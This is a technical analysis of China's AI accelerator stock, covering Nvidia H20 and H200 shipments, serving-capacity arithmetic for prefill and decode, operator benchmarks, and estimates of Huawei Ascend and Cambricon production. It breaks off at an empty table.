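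Most of the H200s in Hong Kong probably still belonged to Nvidia, or to server makers whose purchases Nvidia does not count as sales to China. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia had recorded at most about $3.4 billion of sales to China over the two quarters. Ownership is inferred from revenue here, but the inference is consistent with IFP's report that Nvidia held a large stock of H200s in early 2026.

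Mainland prices also suggest that few chips were entering. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than six million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, or more than 750,000 yuan (over $100,000) per chip. That was about three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that this was a quote, not a confirmed sale. It also cites a university tender of 21 October that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Even the lower price is more than twice what Nvidia earns per Hopper chip elsewhere, and such a premium would be unlikely to last if 600,000 more chips could enter freely.

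The stock had still not been released in mid-November, days before Nvidia announced its halt in shipments. The halt and Nvidia's outlook both suggest that no large release was imminent, though neither rules out Beijing admitting chips that a Chinese buyer has already paid for.

### Reconciling 678,000 chips with almost no recorded sales

IDC put Nvidia's share of China's AI data-centre chip market at 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, although Huang has said that US restrictions cut it from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

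The gap between IDC's counts and Nvidia's deliveries predates H200 sales, so a good explanation for 2026 should also work for 2025. A fall of 44 per cent to 678,000 implies that IDC counted about 1.21 million Nvidia accelerators in the first half of 2025. Nvidia delivered about 400,000 H20s between late January and the ban on 9 April, and at the previous year's average rate it would have delivered about 80,000 more in the first weeks of January. That leaves more than 700,000 chips in IDC's count that were not newly sold H20s. For the second half of 2025, IDC's figures imply up to 1.2 million foreign accelerators, when Nvidia was selling H20s in the thousands.

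Nvidia can still sell China some workstation and graphics cards that fall below the US export thresholds. These aren't designed for large data centres, but Chinese companies want them for AI. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of one new model, the RTX PRO 5500, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders exceed six million. If IDC counts such cards as accelerators, Nvidia could have a third of the Chinese market by units sold while its data-centre revenue from China is close to zero.

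The RTX PRO 5500 can't account for the 678,000 because it arrived too late. One source told Reuters that Nvidia expected to fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the quantities requested, and Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers expect just tens of thousands of cards by early 2027. The orders show that the demand exists and that the sales are legal, but it is an inference that earlier cards of the same class made up much of IDC's count.

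According to Nvidia's accounts, customers headquartered in China spent about $15 billion on products other than the H20 in the year to January 2026. IDC's figures imply about 1.9 million foreign accelerators in 2025 beyond the H20s that Nvidia sold that year. Dividing the spending by the number of accelerators gives a rough average of $7,900 per card, which is plausible for a mixture of workstation and high-end gaming cards. But this assumes that the customers spent the whole $15 billion on such cards, which is unlikely. Lower-grade cards could therefore explain most of the gap only if many of them were cheap or if Chinese users bought them through distributors based elsewhere.

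The first half of 2026 gives a similar result. At $11,400 each, 678,000 cards would cost $7.7 billion, or nearly $3.9 billion a quarter. The Nvidia division that would naturally include workstation cards, now reported as Edge Computing, had worldwide revenue of $8.2 billion in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer. Chinese purchases could hardly have made up almost half of that, so if this explanation is right, the typical card must have cost much less than $11,400.

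Server makers and distributors could have bought H20s before the ban and delivered them to customers a year later. A survey that counts finished servers would then record the shipments long after Nvidia recorded the revenue. Chinese firms stockpiled heavily in early 2025, so some of this surely happened, but no source reports a large unsold stock inside China in 2026.

The numbers also rule it out as the main explanation. IDC's figures imply about three million foreign accelerators between January 2025 and June 2026. Nvidia sold China only 1.5 million H20s in total, and customers had probably installed most of the 2024 deliveries before IDC's 2025 count began. Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s left over in 2025, which is close to the 678,000, but sending them to China would have brought in over $6 billion that Nvidia never recorded.

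IDC's count of 678,000 may include smuggled chips, but no source reports how many, if any. IDC has not excluded restricted chips, and Reuters' sources confirm that some H200s have reached the mainland by indirect routes. Sellers there also offer servers with Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan each.

Smuggled chips are unlikely to make up most of the 678,000. At the late-2025 price of about $35,000 per H200, that many chips would have cost Chinese companies about $24 billion in six months, and Blackwell chips would have cost far more. A supply of that size would also make it hard to explain why the price of an H200 server then tripled. A survey that relies on suppliers and server makers would probably miss many smuggled chips anyway.

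**Different definitions.** The rival research firm TrendForce estimated that foreign suppliers had 34 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025 and forecast that their share would fall to 21 per cent in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). (The 34 per cent matches Nvidia's share in IDC's later report only by coincidence.) IDC's figures imply a foreign share of 59 per cent for 2025. The gap of 25 percentage points is too wide to be ordinary estimation error, so the two firms are almost certainly counting different things.

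If TrendForce's shares refer to numbers of chips, and if it counted the same 1.65 million domestic chips as IDC, its total would be 2.5 million, including about 850,000 foreign chips. IDC's count would then include some 1.5 million foreign units that TrendForce leaves out. These may well be cards that buyers install in workstations or ordinary servers, since TrendForce measures AI servers. Neither assumption is verified, but the existence of the lower-grade cards points to the same explanation.

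The sources may also define "China" differently. If IDC counts Hong Kong, and if most of the H200 stock had arrived there by June, those 600,000 chips could make up nearly 90 per cent of Nvidia's total for the first half of 2026. This is possible, since no source shows when the stock built up, but it would not explain IDC's high count for 2025, when no licensed H200s had been shipped. IDC might also count chips that Chinese companies buy for data centres abroad, but the press reports describe the figures as shipments in China.

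Lower-grade cards, together with a broad definition of an accelerator, most likely explain the bulk of the 678,000. Lower-grade cards are the only candidate that is legal, available in large numbers and consistent with both years of IDC data, although this judgement could change if IDC's product list contradicts it. Smuggled chips and old stock probably account for smaller shares.

Nvidia's revenue is therefore the safer basis for counting compliant data-centre chips, and it adds almost no H20s and perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 H200s to the total. The effect of those H200s on estimated capacity depends on how capacity is measured. In arithmetic throughput, 50,000 H200s equal about 334,000 H20s, more than a fifth of all H20s sold to China, but they equal only 60,000 in memory bandwidth.

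## From chip counts to serving capacity

Each of China's 1.5 million H20s has 0.15 times an H100's arithmetic speed but 1.19 times its memory bandwidth. These ratios differ by a factor of eight, so the stock's serving capacity depends on how much arithmetic and how much memory traffic a request needs.

Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, combines the two specifications into a single number for each chip, the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. This number is 74 for the H20 and about 590 for the H100. If a task needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory limits the speed of both chips, and the H20's weaker arithmetic doesn't slow it down. Above about 590, arithmetic limits both chips, and the H20's disadvantage is greatest. Liu, who works at the Chinese insurer Taikang, calculated the limits for 16 H20s serving a model of the DeepSeek-V3.2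 type, and those figures are enough to derive both ceilings.

### The prefill ceiling

The model is a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters, but most of its layers contain 256 separate sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only eight of them. About 37 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token. Each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition:

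operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters = 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion

prefill ceiling = operations per second ÷ operations per token

For an H20, this gives 296 trillion ÷ 74 billion, or 4,000 prompt tokens per second. For an H100, it gives about 26,700. Memory bandwidth barely matters here because, at full speed, 16 H20s would need 128 milliseconds of arithmetic for a prompt of 8,192 tokens but only about 15 milliseconds to read the model's parameters.

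Chips never reach full speed. Liu assumes they run at half, which makes the wait 256 milliseconds on 16 H20s and 38 milliseconds on 16 H100s. The calculation also omits most of the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. On the H20s, attention adds at most 25 milliseconds at this prompt length. Its share rises for longer prompts because attention computation grows with the square of the prompt's length.

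### The decode ceiling

A decode step yields one token for every request in the batch. Its duration depends on how many bytes the chips must read, which are the parameters once plus the record of every conversation (the KV cache):

step time = (parameter bytes + batch × context length × stored bytes per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

tokens per second = batch ÷ step time

A mixture of experts complicates the first term, because a larger batch uses more of the experts. If the model routes each token to 8 of 256 experts at random, the expected share of experts in use is 1 − (1 − 8/256)^batch, which is 3 per cent for one request, 40 per cent for 16 and 87 per cent for 64. Each request beyond that adds almost nothing to the parameter traffic.

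The remaining numbers depend on how the operator divides the model between chips. In one of the two layouts Liu analyses, each of the 16 chips holds a sixteenth of the experts, a full copy of everything else, and the records of only its own conversations. The parameters on each chip take up 58.8 gigabytes, which an H20 reads in 14.7 milliseconds. Each conversation of 8,192 tokens adds 0.57 gigabytes, which takes another 0.14 milliseconds to read.

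With one request per chip, memory bandwidth limits the H20 to about 115 tokens per second. With 16 requests per chip, the limit is about 940, eight times as high, because the requests share most of the memory reads. An H100 in the same layout would reach about 790. The H20's limit is 19 per cent higher because it has 19 per cent more memory bandwidth.

### How batch size and context move the limit

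A larger batch lets more requests share each read of the model's parameters, but the chip must still do separate arithmetic for each request. According to Liu, each new token takes about 221 billion operations at 8,192 tokens of context, two-thirds of them for attention. DeepSeek's form of attention keeps a compressed record of the conversation, which reduces memory traffic but adds operations during decode. The H20 needs 0.75 milliseconds for the 221 billion operations, and the H100 needs 0.11.

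An H20 therefore becomes limited by arithmetic at about 24 requests per chip. Adding requests beyond that point makes every user wait longer without increasing total token output. The H100 is still limited by memory bandwidth at that batch size, and it overtakes the H20 at about 30 requests per chip if its memory can hold that many.

Room is a separate constraint. The parameters take up most of an H20's 96 gigabytes, and the conversations have to fit in what remains. Extending Liu's figures to other context lengths gives these limits for one H20 in the group of 16:

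| Context length (tokens) | Requests at which arithmetic becomes the limit | Requests that fit in memory | Arithmetic ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50 | about 320 | 3,200 |
| 8,192 | 24 | 40 | 1,300 |
| 32,768 | 9 | 10 | 450 |

With a longer context, arithmetic becomes the limit at a smaller batch size, even though there is more data to read, because the operations in DeepSeek's attention grow faster than the memory traffic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows the same pattern for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a similar design, on a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. When the prompt grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit falls from 869 to 130. That calculation assumes the chips start on the next prompts while decode is waiting for memory, so its batch sizes are not directly comparable with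 those in the table.

Capacity also depends on the layout. If the operator instead splits every layer across all 16 chips, each chip has to keep a copy of every conversation, and Liu finds that the group runs out of memory at about 70 requests of 8,192 tokens, before arithmetic becomes the limit. Sparse attention, in which the model reads only selected parts of the conversation, cuts the time spent reading records in that layout from 9.2 to 2.3 milliseconds. It doesn't raise the 70-request limit, because any part of the conversation may be needed later and so has to stay in memory.

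AI agents often run into the limit on memory capacity, because they accumulate long histories of files and tool results. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that when memory capacity is the limit, a chip's arithmetic and bandwidth can both be underused. Neither measure then describes what the chip can do. The H20 has 20 per cent more memory than the H100, but in Liu's 16-chip layout it has more than twice as much left for conversations after loading its share of the model. An operator with H100s can make up the difference by spreading the model over more chips.

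### The stock in both units

Multiplying the count of 1.5 million H20s by each specification gives very different totals.

Arithmetic: 1.495 million × 0.15 = 224,000 H100-equivalents

Bandwidth: 1.495 million × 4.0 TB/s = 6.0 million TB/s, and 6.0 million ÷ 3.35 = 1.8 million H100s

Memory capacity comes to 144 million gigabytes, also equal to that of 1.8 million H100s. All three totals are based on the 96-gigabyte H20. Nvidia also made a version with 141 gigabytes and roughly 20 per cent more bandwidth, so if a tenth of the stock were that version, total bandwidth would be 2 per cent higher.

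The arithmetic figure is the right one for work that consists mostly of reading, such as classifying documents or answering a short question about a long report. The bandwidth figure suits long answers written quickly for a few users at a time. Most services do both, and the correct way to combine the figures is by time, because a chip that is slow at one stage spends most of its day on it. If p is the share of an H100's time that a workload spends on prefill:

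one H20 in H100s = 1 ÷ (p ÷ 0.15 + (1 − p) ÷ 1.19)

For a workload that divides an H100's time equally between prefill and decode, an H20 is worth 0.27 of an H100. The whole stock is then worth about 400,000 H100s, which is much closer to the arithmetic figure than to the bandwidth figure. Even if prefill takes only a tenth of the H100's time, an H20 is worth only 0.70 of an H100 and the stock about one million. The bandwidth figure of 1.8 million applies only when there is hardly any prefill and batches are small enough that memory bandwidth limits decode.

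### What operators have measured

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, runs H20 clusters at very large scale. Its engineers published throughputs for DeepSeek-R1, which has the same dimensions as the model above. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on prompts of 4,096 tokens, one server with eight H20s processes 16,500 input tokens per second and a separate eight-H20 server generates 5,700 output tokens per second.

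Results for two less restricted chips, the H100 and the H800, provide a comparison. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s, on prompts of 2,000 tokens. (LMSYS is the organisation behind SGLang, the open-source serving software that both tests used.) *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives DeepSeek's own throughput on the H800. The table shows all three results per chip.

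| Tokens per second per chip | H20, Ant Group | H100, LMSYS | H800, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 2,060 | 6,540 | 4,026 |
| Decode | 714 | 2,790 | 1,850 |

In prefill, the H20 reaches 0.32 of the H100's speed and 0.51 of the H800's, well above the 0.15 that its arithmetic throughput implies. In decode, it reaches only 0.26 and 0.39, far below the 1.19 that its bandwidth implies. The H20 therefore does relatively better in prefill than in decode, the opposite of what its specifications suggest.

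In prefill, Ant reached 52 per cent of the H20's ceiling of 4,000 tokens per second. The H100 test reached 24 per cent of its own ceiling, and DeepSeek's H800s 15 per cent. A faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner and then probably spends more of its time waiting for data from other chips, so it reaches a smaller share of its ceiling.

Decode is slower than the bandwidth suggests because Ant runs large batches. Its highest throughput, 714 tokens per second, comes with 48 requests on each chip, twice the number at which arithmetic becomes the limit for a context of 8,192 tokens. Ant also uses speculative decoding, in which the main model checks several draft tokens at once, and drafting them takes little compute. Each step then yields more than one token for nearly the same memory traffic, but the arithmetic for rejected tokens is wasted. At Ant's settings, memory limits throughput to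 about 4,700 tokens per second and arithmetic limits it to about 1,700. The measured speed is 42 per cent of the arithmetic limit.

Ant's own experiments are consistent with this. With one request per chip, drafting more tokens raised throughput by 21 per cent, from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 requests, it lowered throughput by 18 per cent, from 675 to 554, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the chip running short of arithmetic capacity.

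The comparison isn't controlled. A longer context requires more attention work per token. If arithmetic limits the H20, shortening its prompts from 4,096 tokens to 2,000 would raise its decode speed by about a third, and its ratio to the H100's from 0.26 to about 0.34. The H100 test also spread the model across many more chips, which left more memory for large batches. But the H20 results date from September 2025, four months after the H100 results, so Ant had more software development to draw on.

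At the measured ratios, the whole stock of 1.5 million H20s has the same capacity to serve a model like DeepSeek-R1 as 380,000 to 770,000 H100s or H800s. For services that handle many users at once, that range is better evidence of capacity than either specification.

The early claim by Patel and colleagues that the H20 has a 20 per cent advantage over the H100 holds only for decoding with small batches. A test with a single request supports this narrower claim. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes Ant Group's work on a newer model with 1.6 trillion parameters. With one request at a time, a server of eight H20s with 141 gigabytes each produced up to 271 tokens per second, against 383.7 for Nvidia's much newer B300. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic throughput in the formats each used and 1.67 times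 its memory bandwidth. The claim fails for large batches, where the H100 server in LMSYS's test produced nearly four times as many output tokens as Ant's H20 server.

Throughput also depends on how fast each user wants the answer. Ant sells three tiers of service for DeepSeek-R1. An H20 produces 714 tokens per second when each user can wait up to 70 milliseconds per token, 675 at 50 milliseconds and 423 at 30. Moving from the slowest tier to the fastest roughly doubles the speed each user sees but cuts the chip's output by about 40 per cent. An estimate of serving capacity that does not state the speed per user can be wrong by that much for this reason alone.

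### Discounts from peak to effective compute

Part of the gap between peak and measured performance arises inside the chip. On the cluster of 16 H20s, Liu found that the routines used in production reached 89 per cent of the rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, and that memory bandwidth reached 81 per cent of its rating. These figures are about the best an operator can expect.

A complete serving system falls short of its chips' peak performance. Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. The model fit the results best with chips running at 65 per cent of peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of peak bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend exchanging data with each other, which the model does not treat separately. These adjustments cut the estimated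 output of a GB200 rack from about 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

**Networking.** The H20 connects to other chips in its own server at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the H800. But Ant's H20 servers have half as many network connections to other servers as the H800 servers they were compared with. Liu's cluster achieved 43 gigabytes per second between servers during decode, on a network rated at 100. In the layout with experts divided among 16 chips, network traffic takes 10.7 milliseconds per step and memory access takes 15.3. If the software overlaps the two perfectly, the network adds no time. If nothing overlaps, including the arithmetic, the step takes 28.9 milliseconds and throughput is almost halved.

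Using more chips can make this worse. When Ant divided the experts among 32 chips instead of 16, the share of expert traffic that stayed inside a server fell from about 50 to 25 per cent. At 32 requests per chip, throughput dropped from 675 to 585 tokens per second, but at eight requests per chip, the larger group was slightly faster because each chip had fewer experts to read from memory.

Better software alone can improve performance as much as a new generation of chip. Over several rounds of work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Ant's engineers raised decode output on the 141-gigabyte H20 from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip, at the same context length and number of requests. Their best result, about 760, slightly exceeds what Ant had achieved a year earlier with DeepSeek-R1, a model less than half the size. Prefill was about half as fast for the new model as for the old one, at 8,450 input tokens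 per second per server compared with 16,500.

An estimate based on a 2025 benchmark may therefore be too low for a well-run H20 cluster in late 2026, though it may still be too high for a smaller Chinese company without Ant's engineers.

A newer model can change the effect of context length. In the same tests, with eight requests per chip in a group of 16, increasing the context from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens lowered V4-Pro's output by only 14 per cent, from 397 to 341 tokens per second. But at 256,000 tokens, eight requests filled the memory. At one million tokens, only two fitted, and output fell to about 107 tokens per second. For long contexts, memory capacity replaced arithmetic and bandwidth as the main constraint.

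Developers increasingly store and run models in 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do arithmetic directly in that format, but the H20 can't. On the H20, Ant's software stores the model's expert weights in 4 bits and does the arithmetic in 8. This saves memory, which in one layout made room for 1.7 times as many tokens of conversation, but it doesn't speed up the arithmetic. A Blackwell chip's peak arithmetic speed is about 17 times the H20's when both use 8 bits, and 45.6 times when the Blackwell chip uses 4.

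The older A100 and A800 have a similar problem. Their H100-equivalents are based on their speed on 8-bit integers, but neither chip can do the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek's models use. An operator who runs such a model in 16-bit numbers gets half that speed, which would reduce the two chips' combined contribution from about 100,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents.

Benchmarks don't account for the hours when a fleet has little demand. Ant runs two prefill servers for every pair of decode servers, partly to stop requests from queueing, so some of that capacity must be idle much of the time. If a fleet is busy half the time on average, its daily output is half of what the benchmark implies.

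Which of these discounts apply depends on the starting figure. Throughput measured on a working system already includes the losses from networking, software and number formats, so it needs only a discount for utilisation. An estimate that starts from peak specifications needs the other discounts too. Epoch AI's 30 per cent figure for bandwidth and Liu's 81 per cent figure overlap, so applying both would count the same loss twice.

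Caching increases serving capacity. When a new request repeats text that the system has already processed, the operator can reuse the stored record and skip that part of prefill. On DeepSeek's H800s, 56.3 per cent of prompt tokens were already in the cache, which raised prefill from 4,026 to 9,213 tokens per second per chip. Agents benefit most, since each of their requests repeats nearly all of the previous one. But the records take up storage, and a system that runs out of space must compute them again.

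Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test of this by the companies WEKA and Nebius, which ran coding agents on a server with eight B300s for eight hours. When the server relied on the chips' own memory, 60 per cent of its prefill work repeated earlier work. Adding shared storage increased output per chip 3.7-fold. Repeating prefill would be especially wasteful on an H20 because arithmetic is its scarce resource, so storage attached to Chinese clusters could add substantial capacity that is not reflected in chip counts.

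### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index meant to replace arithmetic speed alone as the standard for comparing chips at inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) bases the index on arithmetic speed, memory and communication between chips. Its values are model estimates, not benchmark results, of how much work each chip would do on a fixed set of agent workloads. They are given in GB300-equivalents. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72.

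According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on this measure, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic throughput. Much of the difference comes from the links between chips. The GB300 has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the B300, which uses the same generation of silicon but comes in servers of eight, because 72 GB300s can exchange data at full speed. A large mixture-of-experts model can therefore spread across the whole rack without slow traffic between servers, which leaves each chip more memory for conversations.

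At least one test makes a factor of 25 plausible. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports benchmark results for coding agents in which each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and each H200 supported 1.4. That is a ratio of 41, even though the H200 has more memory and bandwidth than the H100.

Comparisons with the H100 give a rough estimate of the H20's serving capacity. If an H100 is worth a twenty-fifth of a GB300, the stock of 1.5 million H20s equals about 9,000 GB300s when an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, and about 71,000 when it counts as 1.19. The ratios measured with DeepSeek-R1 give between 15,000 and 31,000. The true value for agents could be higher, because they have long contexts and the H20 has more memory than the H100. All these estimates are below the 89,000 GB300s that a comparison of 8-bit arithmetic would give.

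Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates the H20's serving capacity relative to an H100, whose memory is no better. It overstates the H20's capacity relative to the racks that American companies are now installing, because it ignores those racks' gains in memory and links.

The same distinction affects estimates of growth. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applied the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because the newer chips make better use of each operation. China's stock of H20s has hardly changed since April 2025. After a year of growth at those rates, a fixed stock's share of the world total would fall to 38 per cent of its former level in arithmetic and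 22 per cent in capacity to run agents.

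## Estimates of Huawei and other Chinese production

Legal imports have added little to China's stock of data-centre chips since April 2025, so much of the growth since then has come from Chinese designers. Huawei is the largest of them, but it doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Analysts therefore estimate how many parts Huawei could obtain and how many chips it could build from them.

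### From wafers and memory to finished chips

An accelerator contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, packaged together with memory. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, prints many dies at once on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across. Defects ruin some of the dies, and the share that works is the yield. This gives two limits on output:

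logic limit = (wafers × dies per wafer × yield + dies in stock) ÷ dies per chip

memory limit = memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip

The scarcer of dies and memory limits how many chips a company can finish. A company with dies for a million chips and memory for 300,000 can finish at most 300,000, even if it buys more wafers. Packaging causes further losses, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of Huawei's packages work.

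The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put yields below 50 per cent at SMIC, China's leading foundry, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. At a 50 per cent yield, one wafer produces about 40 working dies, enough for about 20 chips before packaging losses.

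The yield could be much lower, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70 per cent for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield 12 per cent for an 800-square-millimetre die. The same formula gives 18 per cent for the 910C's dies, or about seven chips per wafer. The true yield is probably higher, because makers can use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part.

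For two years Huawei largely avoided this problem by using foreign parts. It obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). SemiAnalysis calculated that these dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs, an older chip with one die, and 1.05 million 910Cs.

Chinese companies also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including seven million in the month between the December 2024 announcement of US controls and the compliance deadline. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

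### Competing totals for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI collected estimates from the brokerage Bernstein, the Chinese news site 36kr, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* adds a Wall Street Journal estimate, and McGuire cites people familiar with Huawei's plans.

| Estimate | Ascends in 2024 | Ascends in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 507,000 | 805,000 |
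| Wall Street Journal | – | 800,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 |
| 36kr | about 400,000 (910B only) | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | – | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 (910C only) |
| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | 200,000 |

The Financial Times estimate for 2024 is the outlier. Blablová and Rahman also used 200,000 chips in a July 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, but Epoch AI's later synthesis estimates about 400,000 910Bs plus 50,000 910Cs.

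The estimated computing capacity of Huawei's 2025 production depends on the split between 910Bs and 910Cs as much as on the total number of chips. SemiAnalysis counts 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs, while Bernstein expects 350,000 of each. Bernstein's total is 13 per cent lower, but its computing capacity is 30 per cent lower, at about 390,000 H100e compared with SemiAnalysis's 560,000, because a 910C has more than twice the arithmetic speed of a 910B.

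Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimates about 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs for 2025. It puts total output at 180,000 H100e in 2024 (90% interval: 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). The 2025 interval looks too narrow, since Bernstein's estimate falls outside it.

Huawei's two-year total of 710,000 H100e is about three times that of all the H20s sold to China. But the H20s have about twice the total memory bandwidth, at 6.0 million terabytes per second compared with about 3.0 million for the Ascends.

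McGuire reports SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. But the SemiAnalysis study gives 250,000 to 300,000 as a forecast for 2026, based on Chinese-made memory alone. McGuire's "aggressive" scenario of 800,000 chips in 2025 is therefore close to what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider most likely. His main conclusion still holds, because even in that scenario Huawei produces only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

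### What the figure of 200,000 could mean

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Taken literally, that definition can't explain the figure of 200,000 chips, because they would need Chinese HBM and hardly any existed in 2025. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that even in 2026, Chinese HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 Ascends.

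A looser version, in which the logic die is Chinese and the memory is foreign, could be right. SemiAnalysis's estimate of output for 2024 and 2025 implies about two million dies, or 2.5 million allowing for packaging losses, so TSMC's 2.9 million could have covered all of it. SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, and chips with SMIC dies could have numbered 200,000 or several times that. A teardown found TSMC dies and Korean memory in a 910C, but this is weak evidence of the proportion of all chips that used them.

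The department may also have been wrong. It gave its figure in June 2025, with half the year left, and IDC counted just over 300,000 Huawei chips in its survey for the first six months alone. McGuire describes the 200,000 as covering all of China's AI chips, which is even less plausible because Cambricon alone sold more than half that number.

The origin of a chip's parts doesn't affect its inference capacity, because a 910C with a TSMC die runs inference as well as one with a SMIC die. The 200,000 figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many Ascends China gained in 2025. The origin does matter for estimates of later years, when the foreign parts run out.

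### Cambricon and the smaller makers

Cambricon, a Beijing designer whose chips SMIC manufactures, is easier to count because it publishes unit sales. Its 2025 annual report gives 117,436 chips across all products. To isolate the Siyuan 590, its main data-centre chip, Epoch AI subtracts the small chips that Cambricon sells for use in other devices:

Total sales in 2024, from the reported growth rate: 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 = 38,943

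Small chips in 2024: 38,943 − 25,042 Siyuan 590s = 13,901, at about 471 yuan each

Small chips in 2025: 3.39 million yuan of revenue ÷ 471 yuan = about 7,200

Siyuan 590s in 2025: 117,436 − 7,200 = about 110,000

Epoch AI simplifies by treating all 25,042 chips that Cambricon produced in 2024 as Siyuan 590s. The figure agrees with outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000, and the result for 2025 hardly depends on this assumption. The 2025 count would be 117,000 if Cambricon had sold no small chips that year, and about 104,000 if it had sold as many as in 2024. The implied price of 58,760 yuan (about $8,500) is also just below the market price reported that September.

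At 0.26 H100e each, the 110,000 chips come to about 29,000 H100e, or 5 per cent of Huawei's output that year. The chip's specifications are less certain than its sales. Other reports quote a 16-bit speed that would make it about a third more powerful.

IDC provides the only available counts for the other small makers. The numbers below are its market shares for the first half of 2026 multiplied by its total of about two million chips. Each could be off by up to 10,000 chips because IDC gives shares as whole percentages.

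| Maker | Owner | Chips shipped, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head | Alibaba | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | listed company | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | Baidu | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | listed company | about 60,000 |

Converting these counts into computing power requires knowing which chip models the makers shipped. Cambricon's total nearly matches its figure for all of 2025, but is well behind the pace needed to reach the 2026 target of 500,000 that Bloomberg reported.

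### The Ascend 950 and the memory shortage

In 2026 Huawei began to offer its newest processor with two kinds of memory. The Ascend 950PR, in mass production since the first quarter, is designed for prefill, and the 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, has the faster memory that decode needs. Both use the same logic dies and have about half the 8-bit speed of an H100.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H20 |
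|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 296 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 144 or 96 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Operations per byte read | 625 | 250 | 74 |

The 950PR is strong at prefill, which is a weakness of the H20. For a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, the 950PR's theoretical maximum is about 13,500 prefill tokens per second, compared with 4,000 for the H20. The 950DT has the same bandwidth as the H20 and more than three times its arithmetic speed, so it should do better at decode when batches are large.

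Epoch AI attributes the split to a lack of HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in volume. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules appear too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei also shrank each logic die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC's yields on large dies are poor.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 adds up the chips that each source of memory could support. The last column follows from the chips' peak speeds.

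| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
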